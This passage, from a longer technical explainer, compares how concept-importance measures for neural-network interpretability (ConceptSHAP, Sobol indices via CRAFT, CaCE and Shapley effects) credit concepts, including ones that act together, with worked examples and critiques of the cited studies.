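Yeh and colleagues estimated their scores with KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to the values of different subsets of concepts, but they do not specify whether they retrained the mapping r for each subset. One of their experiments used 53 concepts, which have about nine quadrillion subsets, too many to retrain r for each. A conference reviewer of their paper noted that the best r depends on the chosen concepts and found the notation for it confusing. Omidshafiei and colleagues repeat the definition that uses the best r for each set, but they describe training only one mapping per task, which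 suggests that they kept r fixed.

### Scores for a single class

ConceptSHAP as defined so far gives each concept one score for the whole network. To get a score specific to zebras, Yeh and colleagues compute completeness from the accuracy on zebra photographs alone, with an r trained on all the classes, and then apply the same Shapley formula. A concept's overall score is the average of its class scores, weighted by class size.

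The empty set is a bigger problem for class scores. With no concepts, the network gives every photograph the same label, so it is right about all the photographs of one class and wrong about all the others. The empty set's completeness is therefore far above zero for that class and slightly below zero for the rest, even if all the classes are the same size. To make a class's scores add up to its completeness, one has to correct for this.

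### The first experiments

Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on artificial images with up to 15 kinds of shape, in random colours and positions. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, showed whether the third shape was present. A good method should find those five shapes and ignore the other ten.

The researchers used each method to find five concepts, then showed people the ten image patches closest to each concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. The 20 participants were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, and eight of them assessed each method. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness-based method, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.8 for ordinary clustering and 3.0 for a version of ACE that used the same patches.

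This is good evidence for the method's way of finding concepts, but it does not test ConceptSHAP, because the paper does not compare the five shapes' scores with their true importance. The method also had the highest completeness, which is less impressive because it was the only one that optimised for it.

The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a classifier with 90% accuracy. The algorithm produced 70 concept vectors. Yeh and colleagues removed one of any pair that pointed in almost the same direction, which left 53. They then computed a ConceptSHAP score for each remaining concept and each class.

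Many concepts were important for several classes. One was an oval head with large, round, black eyes, shared by rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another was a more rectangular head, shared by bobcats, lions, tigers and gorillas. A concept that looked like grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the animals' habitat. The score alone can't show whether the grass also influences the classifier.

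The third experiment used film reviews from IMDB, which a network classified as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Just four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. Their ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 rather than 0.97.

The efficiency condition requires the scores to add up to 0.97 if the empty set scores zero. The paper's appendix does not explain the gap between 0.97 and their actual sum. A nonzero score for the empty set would explain it only if one label were right for about 53% of the reviews, but the standard IMDB collection is half positive and half negative. The gap seems more likely to come from the regression estimate, or from differences between training runs if the researchers trained r more than once. It is larger than the difference between the top two scores, so their order may not be reliable.

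### Adding phrases to the reviews

Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the four concepts influenced the network's output. For each concept, they took the 500 ten-word phrases with the closest activations and added five of them, chosen at random, to the end of every test review. One phrase for the first concept was "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". Without the added phrases, the average output was 0.516 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

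| Concept | Frequent words in its phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average output with phrases added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

All four concepts moved the output in the direction one would expect from their words, but the sizes of the changes do not match the ConceptSHAP scores. Phrases for concept 1 had nearly three times the effect of phrases for concept 2, yet concept 2 has the higher score. Concept 4 has the lowest score but the second-largest effect.

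Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may be better at detecting mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 has difficulty explaining. A review that calls a film "awful" is easy to classify, but many unhappy reviewers write things like "not as funny as it should be", and without concept 2, r might mislabel those reviews. Concept 2 would then add more to the completeness score even though its phrases have a weaker effect on the output. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the definition of completeness, which counts correct labels. Pushing an already negative review further toward zero doesn't raise the score.

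For the same reason, a rare concept can have a large effect but a low ConceptSHAP. If one review in a thousand contained a phrase that always reversed the network's decision, adding the phrase to all the other reviews would reverse those decisions too. The phrase's ConceptSHAP would still be close to zero, because knowing about it would help with only one review in a thousand.

Adding phrases is a rough intervention, loosely similar to CaCE. It leaves the reviews ending in disconnected fragments, and a phrase can contain more than one concept. For example, one phrase for the mildly positive concept 3 is "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate". Another reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues asked for a control with five random words, in case strange text by itself affected the output, and later marked the concern as addressed by the authors' reply. Strange text alone is unlikely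 to explain all the results in the table, because two of the concepts lowered the output and two raised it.

### Sufficient and necessary concepts

Feng and colleagues describe completeness as measuring one kind of importance, sufficiency. A concept is sufficient for a label if the network gives that label whenever the concept is present. It is necessary if the concept is present whenever the network gives the label. "Cheetah" is sufficient for the label "cat family" but not necessary, since lions are also in the family. For the label "Persian cat", the concept "cat family" is necessary but not sufficient.

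Another approach starts from three axioms that differ from Shapley's. A concept's importance should be a sum over examples. It should not change if one example is split into two with the same concept, the same prediction and half the probability each. And it should be higher when the concept and the prediction agree. Several measures satisfy these axioms. One is the average prediction when the concept is present, which measures sufficiency. Another is the average strength of the concept when the network gives the label, which measures necessity.

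For one concept that is either present or absent, and a network with two possible outputs, they prove that the accuracy at the centre of the completeness score is

½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ)

Here the prediction f(x) is +1 or −1, and the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. Someone who knows only the concept's value does best by guessing the network's more common answer for that value, and the formula gives the share of these guesses that are correct. For the colour of the bars, the average prediction is 0.8 for red and −0.8 for green, so the result is ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9, the nine in ten from before. No training is needed, because the best r for a single concept like this makes the same guesses.

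Their second theorem connects TCAV to necessity, but under much narrower conditions. It applies only to the last layer, and to a version of TCAV that averages the derivatives instead of counting how many are positive. The network must also give the label only when the activations point almost exactly in that label's own direction. The TCAV score is then close to the average strength of the concept among the inputs with that label. Ordinary TCAV scores come from middle layers and use only the signs of the derivatives, so they may not measure anything like this.

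The terms "sufficiency" and "necessity" can also mislead. Feng and colleagues compute both from how often concepts and predictions occur together, without changing any inputs. Of the bars that the network classifies as horizontal, 90% are red, so red is close to both sufficient and necessary in this sense, even though the network does not use colour.

### Shapley values for a single image

The Shapley formula also works with other value functions. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compute scores for individual images. In its method, Neighbor Shapley, the players are the segments of one image, and the value of a group of segments is how much the output for a class falls when they are blanked out. The method doesn't require training r, and its score measures how the network responds to a change in the image instead of how well someone could guess the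 label.

An image can have more than a hundred segments, too many to calculate Shapley values exactly. Neighbor Shapley therefore measures only how a segment combines with its neighbours, the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. This assumes that other segments hardly affect its contribution. In the experiments, Li and colleagues sampled five neighbours for each segment.

The concepts come from clustering similar image segments, much as in ACE. A concept's score in one image is the sum of its segments' values, and its score for a class is the average over all of its segments. For the class "jeep", the front window was the most important concept in one photograph, but the body of the car was the most important in another where the window was out of sight.

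To test the class scores, they removed the five top-ranked concepts from photographs of 20 classes. The classifier's accuracy fell to 4.7%, compared with 17.9% for ACE's ranking. When they started from nothing and added the top five concepts, accuracy reached 67.8%, compared with 48.6% for ACE. Most of this improvement did not require Shapley values. Ranking concepts by blanking out one segment at a time and measuring the fall in output gave 8.4% and 61.4% on the same two tests, so much of the difference comes from measuring the effect of removal directly instead of using TCAV scores.

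### Completeness in recent work

Researchers have since questioned whether completeness should depend on a trained r. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) compared three explanations of an object classifier's last layer. The first used the classifier's own weights as concept vectors and importance scores, so it was perfect by construction. The second kept the vectors but made the importance scores random, and the third made both random. A sensible measure should rate the first explanation highest and the third lowest.

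The measure used for completeness instead scored entirely random vectors above the perfect explanation. From the random vectors, r recovered the classifier's top label 97.6% of the time, compared with 9.0% from the perfect explanation. Replacing the importance scores with random ones made no difference, because r never uses them.

The low result for the perfect explanation is probably a failure of training, since the classifier's own weights are enough to predict its label. The high result for random vectors is a bigger problem for the definition. Many random directions can preserve most of the information in the activations, and a flexible r can then extract the label from them. A high completeness score therefore shows that the coefficients contain the information needed to predict the label, but not that the network uses these concepts. Yeh and colleagues partly guard against this by also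 requiring each concept to have similar patches close by.

Kumar and Ahuja's replacement, SURF, has no trained parts. It multiplies each concept coefficient by the concept's importance score, adds the results for each class, and compares the totals with the network's real outputs. The perfect explanation recovered the top label every time, the fully random one 1.3% of the time, and ConceptSHAP's concepts and scores only 6.3% of the time. Kumar and Ahuja argue that people can't follow a complicated r in their heads, so simple addition should be enough to get from an explanation to the output. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to reproduce the network's calculation. But Yeh and colleagues never proposed ConceptSHAP scores as weights for such a sum, so the result doesn't show that the scores divide completeness incorrectly.

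Completeness can also be defined directly from the network's weights. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting an earlier method called MCD. It represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and puts everything the concepts miss into a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the network's output for a class, and completeness is the concepts' share of that output. In one of the paper's examples, it was 0.66.

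This removes the uncertainty about r, but the calculation only works at layers followed by purely linear steps, usually the last one. The other third of the output in that example also belongs to a remainder that nobody can describe. A method that measures completeness doesn't necessarily find concepts that people understand. Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted part of a photograph to one of five concepts. They were right 31% of the time with MCD's concepts and 43% with those from ACE, which doesn't measure completeness. The researchers' new method reached 70%, which they attribute to a better tool for dividing the photographs into segments.

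## How do Sobol indices measure the importance of a concept?

To calculate Sobol indices, a researcher weakens the concepts inside a network by random amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept. This requires no edited photographs or extra network such as r.

The indices are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Physicists, engineers and economists use them to find out which uncertain inputs most affect a model's result. For example, if a flood model has an index of 0.7 for rainfall, 70% of the variance in its forecasts comes from uncertainty about the rain.

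### Splitting the variance

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition splits the output of a function with independent inputs into parts, each of which depends on a different group of inputs:

Y = y₀ + Σ yᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ yᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

Y is the output and y₀ is its average. The main effect of input i is yᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − y₀, which is how far the average output moves from y₀ when Xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. The interaction yᵢⱼ is the average output for given values of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, minus y₀ and both main effects. Interactions among three or more inputs are defined the same way. Because the inputs are independent, these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Y. This is not generally true when the inputs are correlated.

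Suppose a network's output for "bicycle" is X₁X₂, where X₁ is the strength of the concept "wheels" and X₂ is the strength of the concept "frame", and each strength is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average output is 1/4. For a given X₁, the average output over all values of X₂ is X₁/2, so the main effect of the wheels is X₁/2 − 1/4, which has a variance of 1/48. The frame's main effect has the same variance. The interaction is (X₁ − 1/2)(X₂ − 1/2), which has a variance of 1/144. The total variance is 7/144, of which each main effect accounts for three sevenths and the interaction for one seventh.

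The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance due to its main effect:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

Sᵢᵀ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator of the second formula is the output variance that remains when every input except Xᵢ is fixed, averaged over all the values the other inputs can take.

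The wheels and the frame therefore each have a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7. The two total indices add up to 8/7 because both include the interaction. In the staircase lamp example, if each switch is equally likely to be up or down, each has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Total indices add up to 1 only if there are no interactions. Shapley effects, a related measure, divide each interaction among the inputs involved, so they always add up to 1.

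The total index summarises all the combinations that involve a given concept in a single number. Reporting a separate index for every interaction would be impractical, because 25 concepts have about 34 million possible combinations. If a concept's total index is zero, it has no effect on the output anywhere in the range tested. A concept can, like a switch for the lamp, still matter a great deal when only its first-order index is zero.

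### From pixels to concepts

Fel, Cadène and colleagues first used the indices to make heatmaps in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). They divided a photograph into an 11 by 11 grid of regions, darkened each region by a random amount, and recorded the classifier's output. They estimated each region's total index from 3,936 runs on differently darkened copies.

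Comparing the two kinds of index showed which regions mattered only in combination. In a photograph of a lynx, the ear tips mattered to the classifier only if an eye was also visible. Covering one region at a time can miss such effects. For example, if a face is recognisable from either the eyes or the mouth, covering just one may change little.

CRAFT (2022; CVPR 2023) applies the same idea to concept coefficients instead of image regions. There are usually fewer coefficients than regions, and the researcher has to rerun only h, the part of the network after the chosen layer.

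### Finding the concepts with CRAFT

To explain a class such as "chain saw", the researcher first collects images that the network labels "chain saw", whether or not the label is right. Fel and colleagues include misclassified images because leaving them out could hide biases and mistakes.

The researcher then cuts random rectangular crops from the images, enlarges them to the network's usual input size, and runs them through g, the first part of the network. ACE used irregular segments and filled the area around them with a plain colour, which can introduce artifacts. Rectangular crops are closer to the training data of modern networks, which often includes such crops. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the activations over all positions in the crop, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept.

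The result is a table of activations with one row for each crop and one column for each of the layer's p numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it as the product of two smaller tables, neither of which can contain negative numbers:

activations ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists one crop's concept coefficients. The algorithm looks for the U and W that minimize the total squared error. Because no entry in U or W can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which encourages vectors that represent separate parts, such as an engine or a blade. The original activations must also be non-negative, which they are after ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

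Finding the best factorisation is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm alternates between adjusting U with W fixed and adjusting W with U fixed. It may settle on a solution that is not the best, and there is usually more than one solution. But once W is fixed, finding the coefficients for a new image is easy.

Some concepts are hard to interpret, perhaps because the network has already merged several things by that layer. To split such a concept into sub-concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. In a test with 73 people, participants shown a crop with the original concept and one of its sub-concepts chose the sub-concept as the better fit about three-quarters of the time.

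In another experiment, participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted its output for new images. With a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% for those who saw none. With a classifier of two kinds of fox, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none. The explanations included heatmaps showing where each concept was, so these results are only weak evidence about the importance scores on their own.

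### Masking the concepts

The factorisation finds concepts that recur in the activations, but the network may not use them all. To measure the effect of each one, CRAFT draws a random number between 0 and 1 for it, independently of the others. This list of numbers is called a mask. CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by its number, rebuilds the activations from the weakened coefficients, and runs the rest of the network:

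y(m) = h((u ⊙ m) Wᵀ)

Here u is the list of coefficients for one input, m is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. A mask value of 0 removes a concept, 1 leaves it unchanged and 0.5 halves it. The model's output is usually its score for the class being explained. After applying many masks, the researcher can estimate how much of the variance in that score involves each concept.

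The formula gives an index for a single image. A score for the whole class has to combine the indices of many images, for example by averaging them. Each index is a share of the variance in that image's own output, so an image whose output barely changes under any mask counts as much in the average as one whose output changes a lot.

### The Jansen estimator

The definition of the total index asks how much the output varies when only one concept changes. The Jansen estimator measures this by comparing pairs of runs in which only that concept's mask value differs:

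Sᵢᵀ ≈ [ (1 / 2N) Σⱼ (y(mⱼ) − y(mⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² ] / V

The researcher separately draws two sets of N masks, the first of which is labelled m₁ to m_N. The mask mⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a copy of mⱼ with the number for concept i taken from the j-th mask of the second set. The difference y(mⱼ) − y(mⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) is therefore the change in output when concept i gets a new random strength and all other concepts stay the same.

The estimator averages the squares of these differences, so that rises and falls don't cancel out. The factor of 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is, on average, twice its variance. V is the variance of the outputs for the first N masks, and dividing by it turns the result into a share of that variance.

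The estimator for the first-order index compares the outputs for pairs of masks that share only the value for concept i. If concept i largely determines the output on its own, the outputs in each pair will be close even though the other concepts' values differ. The estimator therefore subtracts half the average squared difference between paired outputs from V and divides the result by V.

Estimating both indices for d concepts takes N(d + 2) runs of h for each input, which is 864 runs with 25 concepts and N = 32. Estimating only the total indices takes 832, because their formula does not use the outputs for the second set of masks.

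Fel and colleagues used a quite small N of 32 in later experiments on concepts. With this N, if h is linear and the masks are ordinary random numbers, the numerator for one concept and one input would typically be wrong by about a fifth. CRAFT reduces this error by using a quasi-random sequence, also invented by Sobol', which covers the possible masks more evenly than ordinary random points, which leave clusters and gaps.

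Fel and colleagues' 2021 experiments on heatmaps give some idea of the accuracy. For a 7 by 7 grid of regions, they compared the rankings of regions after 1,000 and 7,000 runs with the ranking after 10,000. The correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 runs (N of about 20) and 0.97 after 7,000. A small N may therefore be enough to find the most important concepts but not to order two with similar scores.

### A linear last layer

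The index has a simple formula if the concepts come from the layer just before the output. In most classifiers, the class score is then a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept makes a separate contribution to it. If uᵢ is the coefficient of concept i and wᵢ is the amount that one unit of the concept adds to the score, its contribution is uᵢwᵢ, and the score under a mask is

y(m) = b + Σ mᵢuᵢwᵢ

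where b is a constant. Each mask value has a variance of 1/12, so concept i adds (uᵢwᵢ)²/12 to the variance of the score. There are no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are equal:

Sᵢ = Sᵢᵀ = (uᵢwᵢ)² / Σ(uⱼwⱼ)²

Suppose three concepts contribute +3, −3 and +1 to the score for "chain saw", and b is zero, so that the score is 1.

| Concept | Contribution | Total Sobol index | Score without the concept |
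|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | +3 | 9/19 ≈ 0.47 | −2 |
| Human head | −3 | 9/19 ≈ 0.47 | 4 |
| Jeans | +1 | 1/19 ≈ 0.05 | 0 |

The engine and the head have the same index, although the engine is the main reason for the label and the head is the main reason against it. Squaring the contributions removes their signs. It also exaggerates their differences, so the engine, which contributes three times as much as the jeans, has nine times the index.

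In this case, occlusion is much simpler and gives more information. It removes one concept at a time and records the fall in the score, which gives exactly +3, −3 and +1 after only four runs. Sobol indices have an advantage in earlier layers, where the effect of a concept can depend on the others.

In their work on heatmaps, Fel and colleagues proposed a signed version to address the loss of sign. It multiplies the total index by +1 if covering the region lowers the output and by −1 if covering it raises the output. They tested both versions by checking whether the highest-scoring region lay on the object the classifier was supposed to find. The signed version did better in three of four comparisons, probably because many of the photographs contained several kinds of object, and hiding one can raise the classifier's score for another. On photographs with a single main object, the signed version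 was worse at predicting which regions would lower the classifier's score when removed. They recommend it only when an image can have several labels.

CRAFT uses the unsigned index. One could add signs to concept scores in the same way, but a single sign can be misleading if a concept raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, as each switch does for the lamp.

### Variation that comes from the masks

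In a flood model, the range of possible rainfall comes from weather records, so the variance of the forecasts represents real uncertainty. In CRAFT, the data determine the concept vectors and coefficients, but the masks vary those coefficients artificially. For example, they make an engine equally likely to appear at 10% or 90% of its strength, which has no basis in the photographs.

A concept can therefore have a high index even if it never varies in the data. If every picture of a chain saw showed the same engine equally clearly, the engine could not explain any differences in the network's output between pictures, but the masks would still vary its strength. This can be useful for learning what the network depends on. However, an index of 0.47 does not mean that the engine explains 47% of the differences in output between real photographs.

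The mask values also don't reflect how concepts occur together. In the data for the red and green bars, colour and orientation match nine times in ten, but their mask values are unrelated. This keeps the inputs independent, as the decomposition requires, but the network then receives combinations that may not appear in its training data.

Another limitation is that a mask can only weaken a concept that is already present. If a photograph shows a plain brown horse, its coefficient for stripes is 0 under every mask, so the Sobol index for stripes is also 0. Adding stripes might still change the label from "horse" to "zebra", and CaCE would count that effect.

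The choice of a uniform distribution matters too, unless the network is linear. Suppose an engine adds 10 points to a score as long as it has at least 5% of its original strength, while a blade adds up to 10 points in proportion to its strength. Removing either one lowers the score by 10 points. But random masks rarely weaken the engine below 5%, so its index is 0.36 and the blade's is 0.64.

Fel and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they applied their method to words in film reviews. Their masks removed half of the words on average, which often destroyed the phrases that determined the network's answer. They tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked words first and measuring the network's performance, so a lower score means a better ranking. For the language model BERT, the score was 0.662, compared with 0.531 for a ranking based on removing one word at a time. When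 they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527.

### Text and later uses

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts CRAFT to text. It replaces image crops with excerpts, which can be whole reviews, clauses or sentences of at least six words. It does not use single words because their meaning is usually too vague without context. Otherwise, it scores concepts as CRAFT does, by factorising the last layer's activations and using random masks and the Jansen estimator.

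Excerpts can be harder to interpret than pictures, so Jourdan and colleagues also measured how much individual words and clauses contribute to each concept. They removed one from a sentence and recorded how much the concept's coefficient fell. This explains what the concept represents, while the Sobol index measures the concept's importance to the classifier.

Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), uses the indices to reduce bias. Her method, TaCo, finds the concepts that matter most for predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a language model's activations, and then removes those concepts. The loss of sign matters less here, because a concept reveals the person's gender whether it indicates "man" or "woman".

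For images, Fel and colleagues reported that Sobol indices predicted the effect of removing concepts better than TCAV did, and *FACE* kept CRAFT's scoring for that reason. *FACE* changed the factorisation because activations rebuilt from the concepts can lead to different predictions from the originals. In a set of photographs that a classifier had all labelled correctly, CRAFT's rebuilt activations gave the right label for only 40% of those in the class "train". An index calculated from these activations measures how the concepts affect predictions that are mostly wrong for that class.

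FACE adds a penalty to the factorisation whenever the rebuilt activations change the network's predicted probabilities. In the same test, it preserved the correct label for every photograph. The penalty can also change which concept has the highest Sobol index. For rabbits, it was the head with CRAFT and the fur on the body with FACE. The paper did not test whether people find FACE's concepts as easy to understand.

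Both methods find a separate, small set of concepts for each class. *FaCT* (2025), which used the Jansen estimator as a baseline, warns that importance measures designed for such sets may be difficult to extend to a large set shared by all classes. The amount of computation alone could be an obstacle, since with N = 32, estimating both indices for 10,000 concepts would take about 320,000 runs of h per image. Skipping concepts whose coefficient in that image is zero could avoid many of these runs.

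## How does each measure credit concepts that act together?

Suppose a network answers "bicycle" only when it detects both wheels and a frame. Neither concept has any effect without the other, so it is unclear how much credit the wheels should get. CaCE, ConceptSHAP and the Sobol indices each give a different value, and models with only two concepts are enough to show why.

In the three models below, the output f depends on concepts A and B. Each concept is present (1) in half of the images and absent (0) in the rest, independently of the other. This leaves out correlation, which causes separate problems. In this setup, the Sobol indices describe variation in the concepts themselves, not in CRAFT's masks.

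### Three models of two concepts

The simplest model adds the effects: f = 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B, where f could be the probability of the label "zebra", A stripes and B grass. Stripes always raise the output by 0.6 and grass by 0.2, so these are their CaCEs. A fair coin toss between two values that differ by d has variance d²/4. Stripes therefore add 0.09 to the variance of the output and grass adds 0.01, which gives Sobol indices of 0.9 and 0.1.

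For ConceptSHAP, we use the model's own predictions as the correct labels and assume that the analyst retrains r for each subset. The four possible outputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is "zebra" exactly when there are stripes. Stripes get a score of 1 and grass gets 0, because grass never changes the predicted label.

The bicycle network is A AND B, which outputs 1 only if both concepts are present. Adding wheels changes the output from 0 to 1 only if there is a frame, so the CaCE of the wheels is 1/2. The output is 1 in a quarter of the images and has a variance of 3/16. The main effect of the wheels, the main effect of the frame and their interaction each contribute 1/16, a third of the total. Each concept's first-order index is therefore 1/3, and its total index, which includes the interaction, is 2/3.

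Always answering "no bicycle" is right for three quarters of the images. Someone who knows only about the wheels can't do better, because a picture with wheels is equally likely to have a frame or not. Each concept therefore adds 0 to completeness if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and its ConceptSHAP is the average of the two, 1/2. This calculation uses the best constant guess as the baseline. With random guessing instead, each concept would get 1/4.

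The staircase lamp follows A XOR B, which outputs 1 if exactly one of the two switches is up. As before, the effects of flipping a switch cancel out in CaCE.

| Model | Concept | CaCE | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B | B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A AND B | each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
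| A XOR B | each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

ConceptSHAP gives the same scores for AND and XOR, although wheels always push the output toward "bicycle", while flipping a switch can change the output in either direction. The scores also depend on the probability threshold for a prediction. If the zebra model answered "zebra" only at probabilities above 0.8, both stripes and grass would have to be present. Its predictions would then follow AND, and each concept would score 1/2, even though the probabilities still come from a simple sum.

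### How CaCE and the Sobol indices are related

For concepts that are either present or absent, CaCE and both Sobol indices depend on the same individual effects. Let D be the individual effect of concept A, which is the output with A minus the output without it. CaCE is the mean of D. Let p be the share of images that contain A, and assume that A is independent of everything else that affects the output.

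The average output is higher by E[D] when A is present than when it is absent. A quantity that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has a variance of p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the values. The first-order index is therefore

S = p(1 − p) (E[D])² / Var(f)

For the total index, the Jansen estimator takes half the average squared change in the output when only A gets a new random value. The old and new values differ with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the output changes by D in one direction or the other, so

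Sᵀ = p(1 − p) E[D²] / Var(f)

The first-order index squares the mean effect, and the total index averages the squared effects. The difference between a mean square and a squared mean is a variance:

Sᵀ − S = p(1 − p) Var(D) / Var(f)

So the gap between the two indices measures how much a concept's effect varies from image to image. The gap is zero for stripes in the zebra model, where D is always 0.6. For the wheels, D is 0 or 1 depending on the frame, and for a lamp switch, D is 1 or −1 depending on the other switch.

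Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, explain the total index with an imaginary twin who grew up in the same environment as a person but whose genes are a new random draw. If genes and environment are independent, the total index of genes for height is 1 minus the correlation between the twins' heights.

A researcher who has measured CaCE by editing images one by one already has a value of D for each image, and can calculate the numerator of the total index by averaging the squares of these values and multiplying by p(1 − p). With Zablocki and colleagues' old-or-young classifier, a receding hairline changed the label in 8% of images but had a CaCE of 0.02, so the mean of D² is 0.08 and the square of the mean of D is 0.0004. If hairlines were independent of everything else in the photographs, the total index would be 200 times the first-order index.

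Part of that ratio comes from using labels instead of probabilities. Even if every change had been toward "old", the mean square would have been 12.5 times the squared mean, because the edit changed only some of the labels. Flaws in the edited images also inflate the mean square. If a flaw raises the output in one image and lowers it in another, the two errors tend to cancel in CaCE, but their squares add up.

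### Rare concepts

CaCE does not include the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of images that contain the concept. This factor is 0.25 for a concept in half of the images, about 0.01 for a concept in 1% of them, and about 0.001 for a concept in 0.1%.

Suppose a watermark appears in one image in a thousand and raises the output by 0.8, while grass appears in half of the images and raises it by 0.1. The CaCE of the watermark is eight times that of grass. But the Sobol indices are 0.20 for the watermark and 0.80 for grass, because grass accounts for most of the variation in the output across the data. CaCE is the better measure for an engineer who worries that someone might add watermarks to many images.

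A rare concept can also get most of the credit when it acts together with a common one. Suppose a network outputs "winter road" only when a picture contains both a road and snow. Roads appear in half of the pictures and snow in 1%, independently. Adding snow changes the output whenever there is a road, so the CaCE of snow is 0.5. Adding a road changes the output only when there is snow, so the CaCE of the road is 0.01. The total index is 0.995 for snow and 0.50 for the road. It is higher for snow because the mean squared effect of snow is 50 times as large as that of the road, while the factor p(1 − p) is only about 25 times as large for the road.

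CRAFT's masks change this calculation because they vary every concept in the same way, however common it is in the data. They also give interactions less weight than coin tosses do. In the earlier example where the output was the product of the strengths of wheels and a frame, the interaction accounted for one seventh of the variance. If coin tosses set each strength to 0 or 1, the product is the same as AND, and the interaction accounts for one third.

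Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, proved a result that explains the difference. If a model's output changes linearly with each mask, masks that take any value between 0 and 1 produce less variance than masks set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. The variance is 3 times smaller for a single concept, 9 times smaller for a pair and 27 times smaller for a group of three. CRAFT's indices may therefore understate how much a network relies on combinations, compared with an experiment that removes concepts entirely.

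### Shapley effects

A Shapley effect is the Shapley value of a concept when the value function is explained variance. The value of a set of concepts is the share of the output's variance that someone could explain by knowing only those concepts. Art Owen proved in 2014 that, for independent inputs, the average over all orders reduces to a simple rule, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate:

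φᵢ = Σ V_S / |S|

The sum runs over every set S that contains concept i. V_S is the share of the variance that comes from the main effect or interaction of exactly the concepts in S, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. Each concept is credited with its whole main effect, half of each two-way interaction it is part of, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

Owen's lecture slides *Sobol' Indices* (2016) illustrate the Shapley value with three people who earn 15 million Swiss francs together. Each could earn 4 million alone. A and B could earn 9 million together, A and C 10 million, and B and C 11 million, so the pairs earn 1, 2 and 3 million more than their members would separately. The separate earnings and these extra amounts add up to 18 million, but the three people earn only 15 million together, so the interaction among all three is −3 million. The Shapley value splits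 each interaction equally among the people involved. A therefore gets 4 million, half of 1 million, half of 2 million and a third of −3 million, or 4.5 million in total. The same calculation gives B 5 million and C 5.5 million.

With explained variance and independent concepts, each part is a variance, so none can be negative. The Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order index, which excludes interactions, and the total index, which includes them in full. With two concepts, it is exactly halfway. For the winter road, the Shapley effects are 0.75 for snow and 0.25 for the road.

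Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, place explanation methods on a similar scale of pure, partial and full effects, which include increasing amounts of interaction. The first-order index is a pure effect, the Shapley effect is a partial one, and the total index is a full one.

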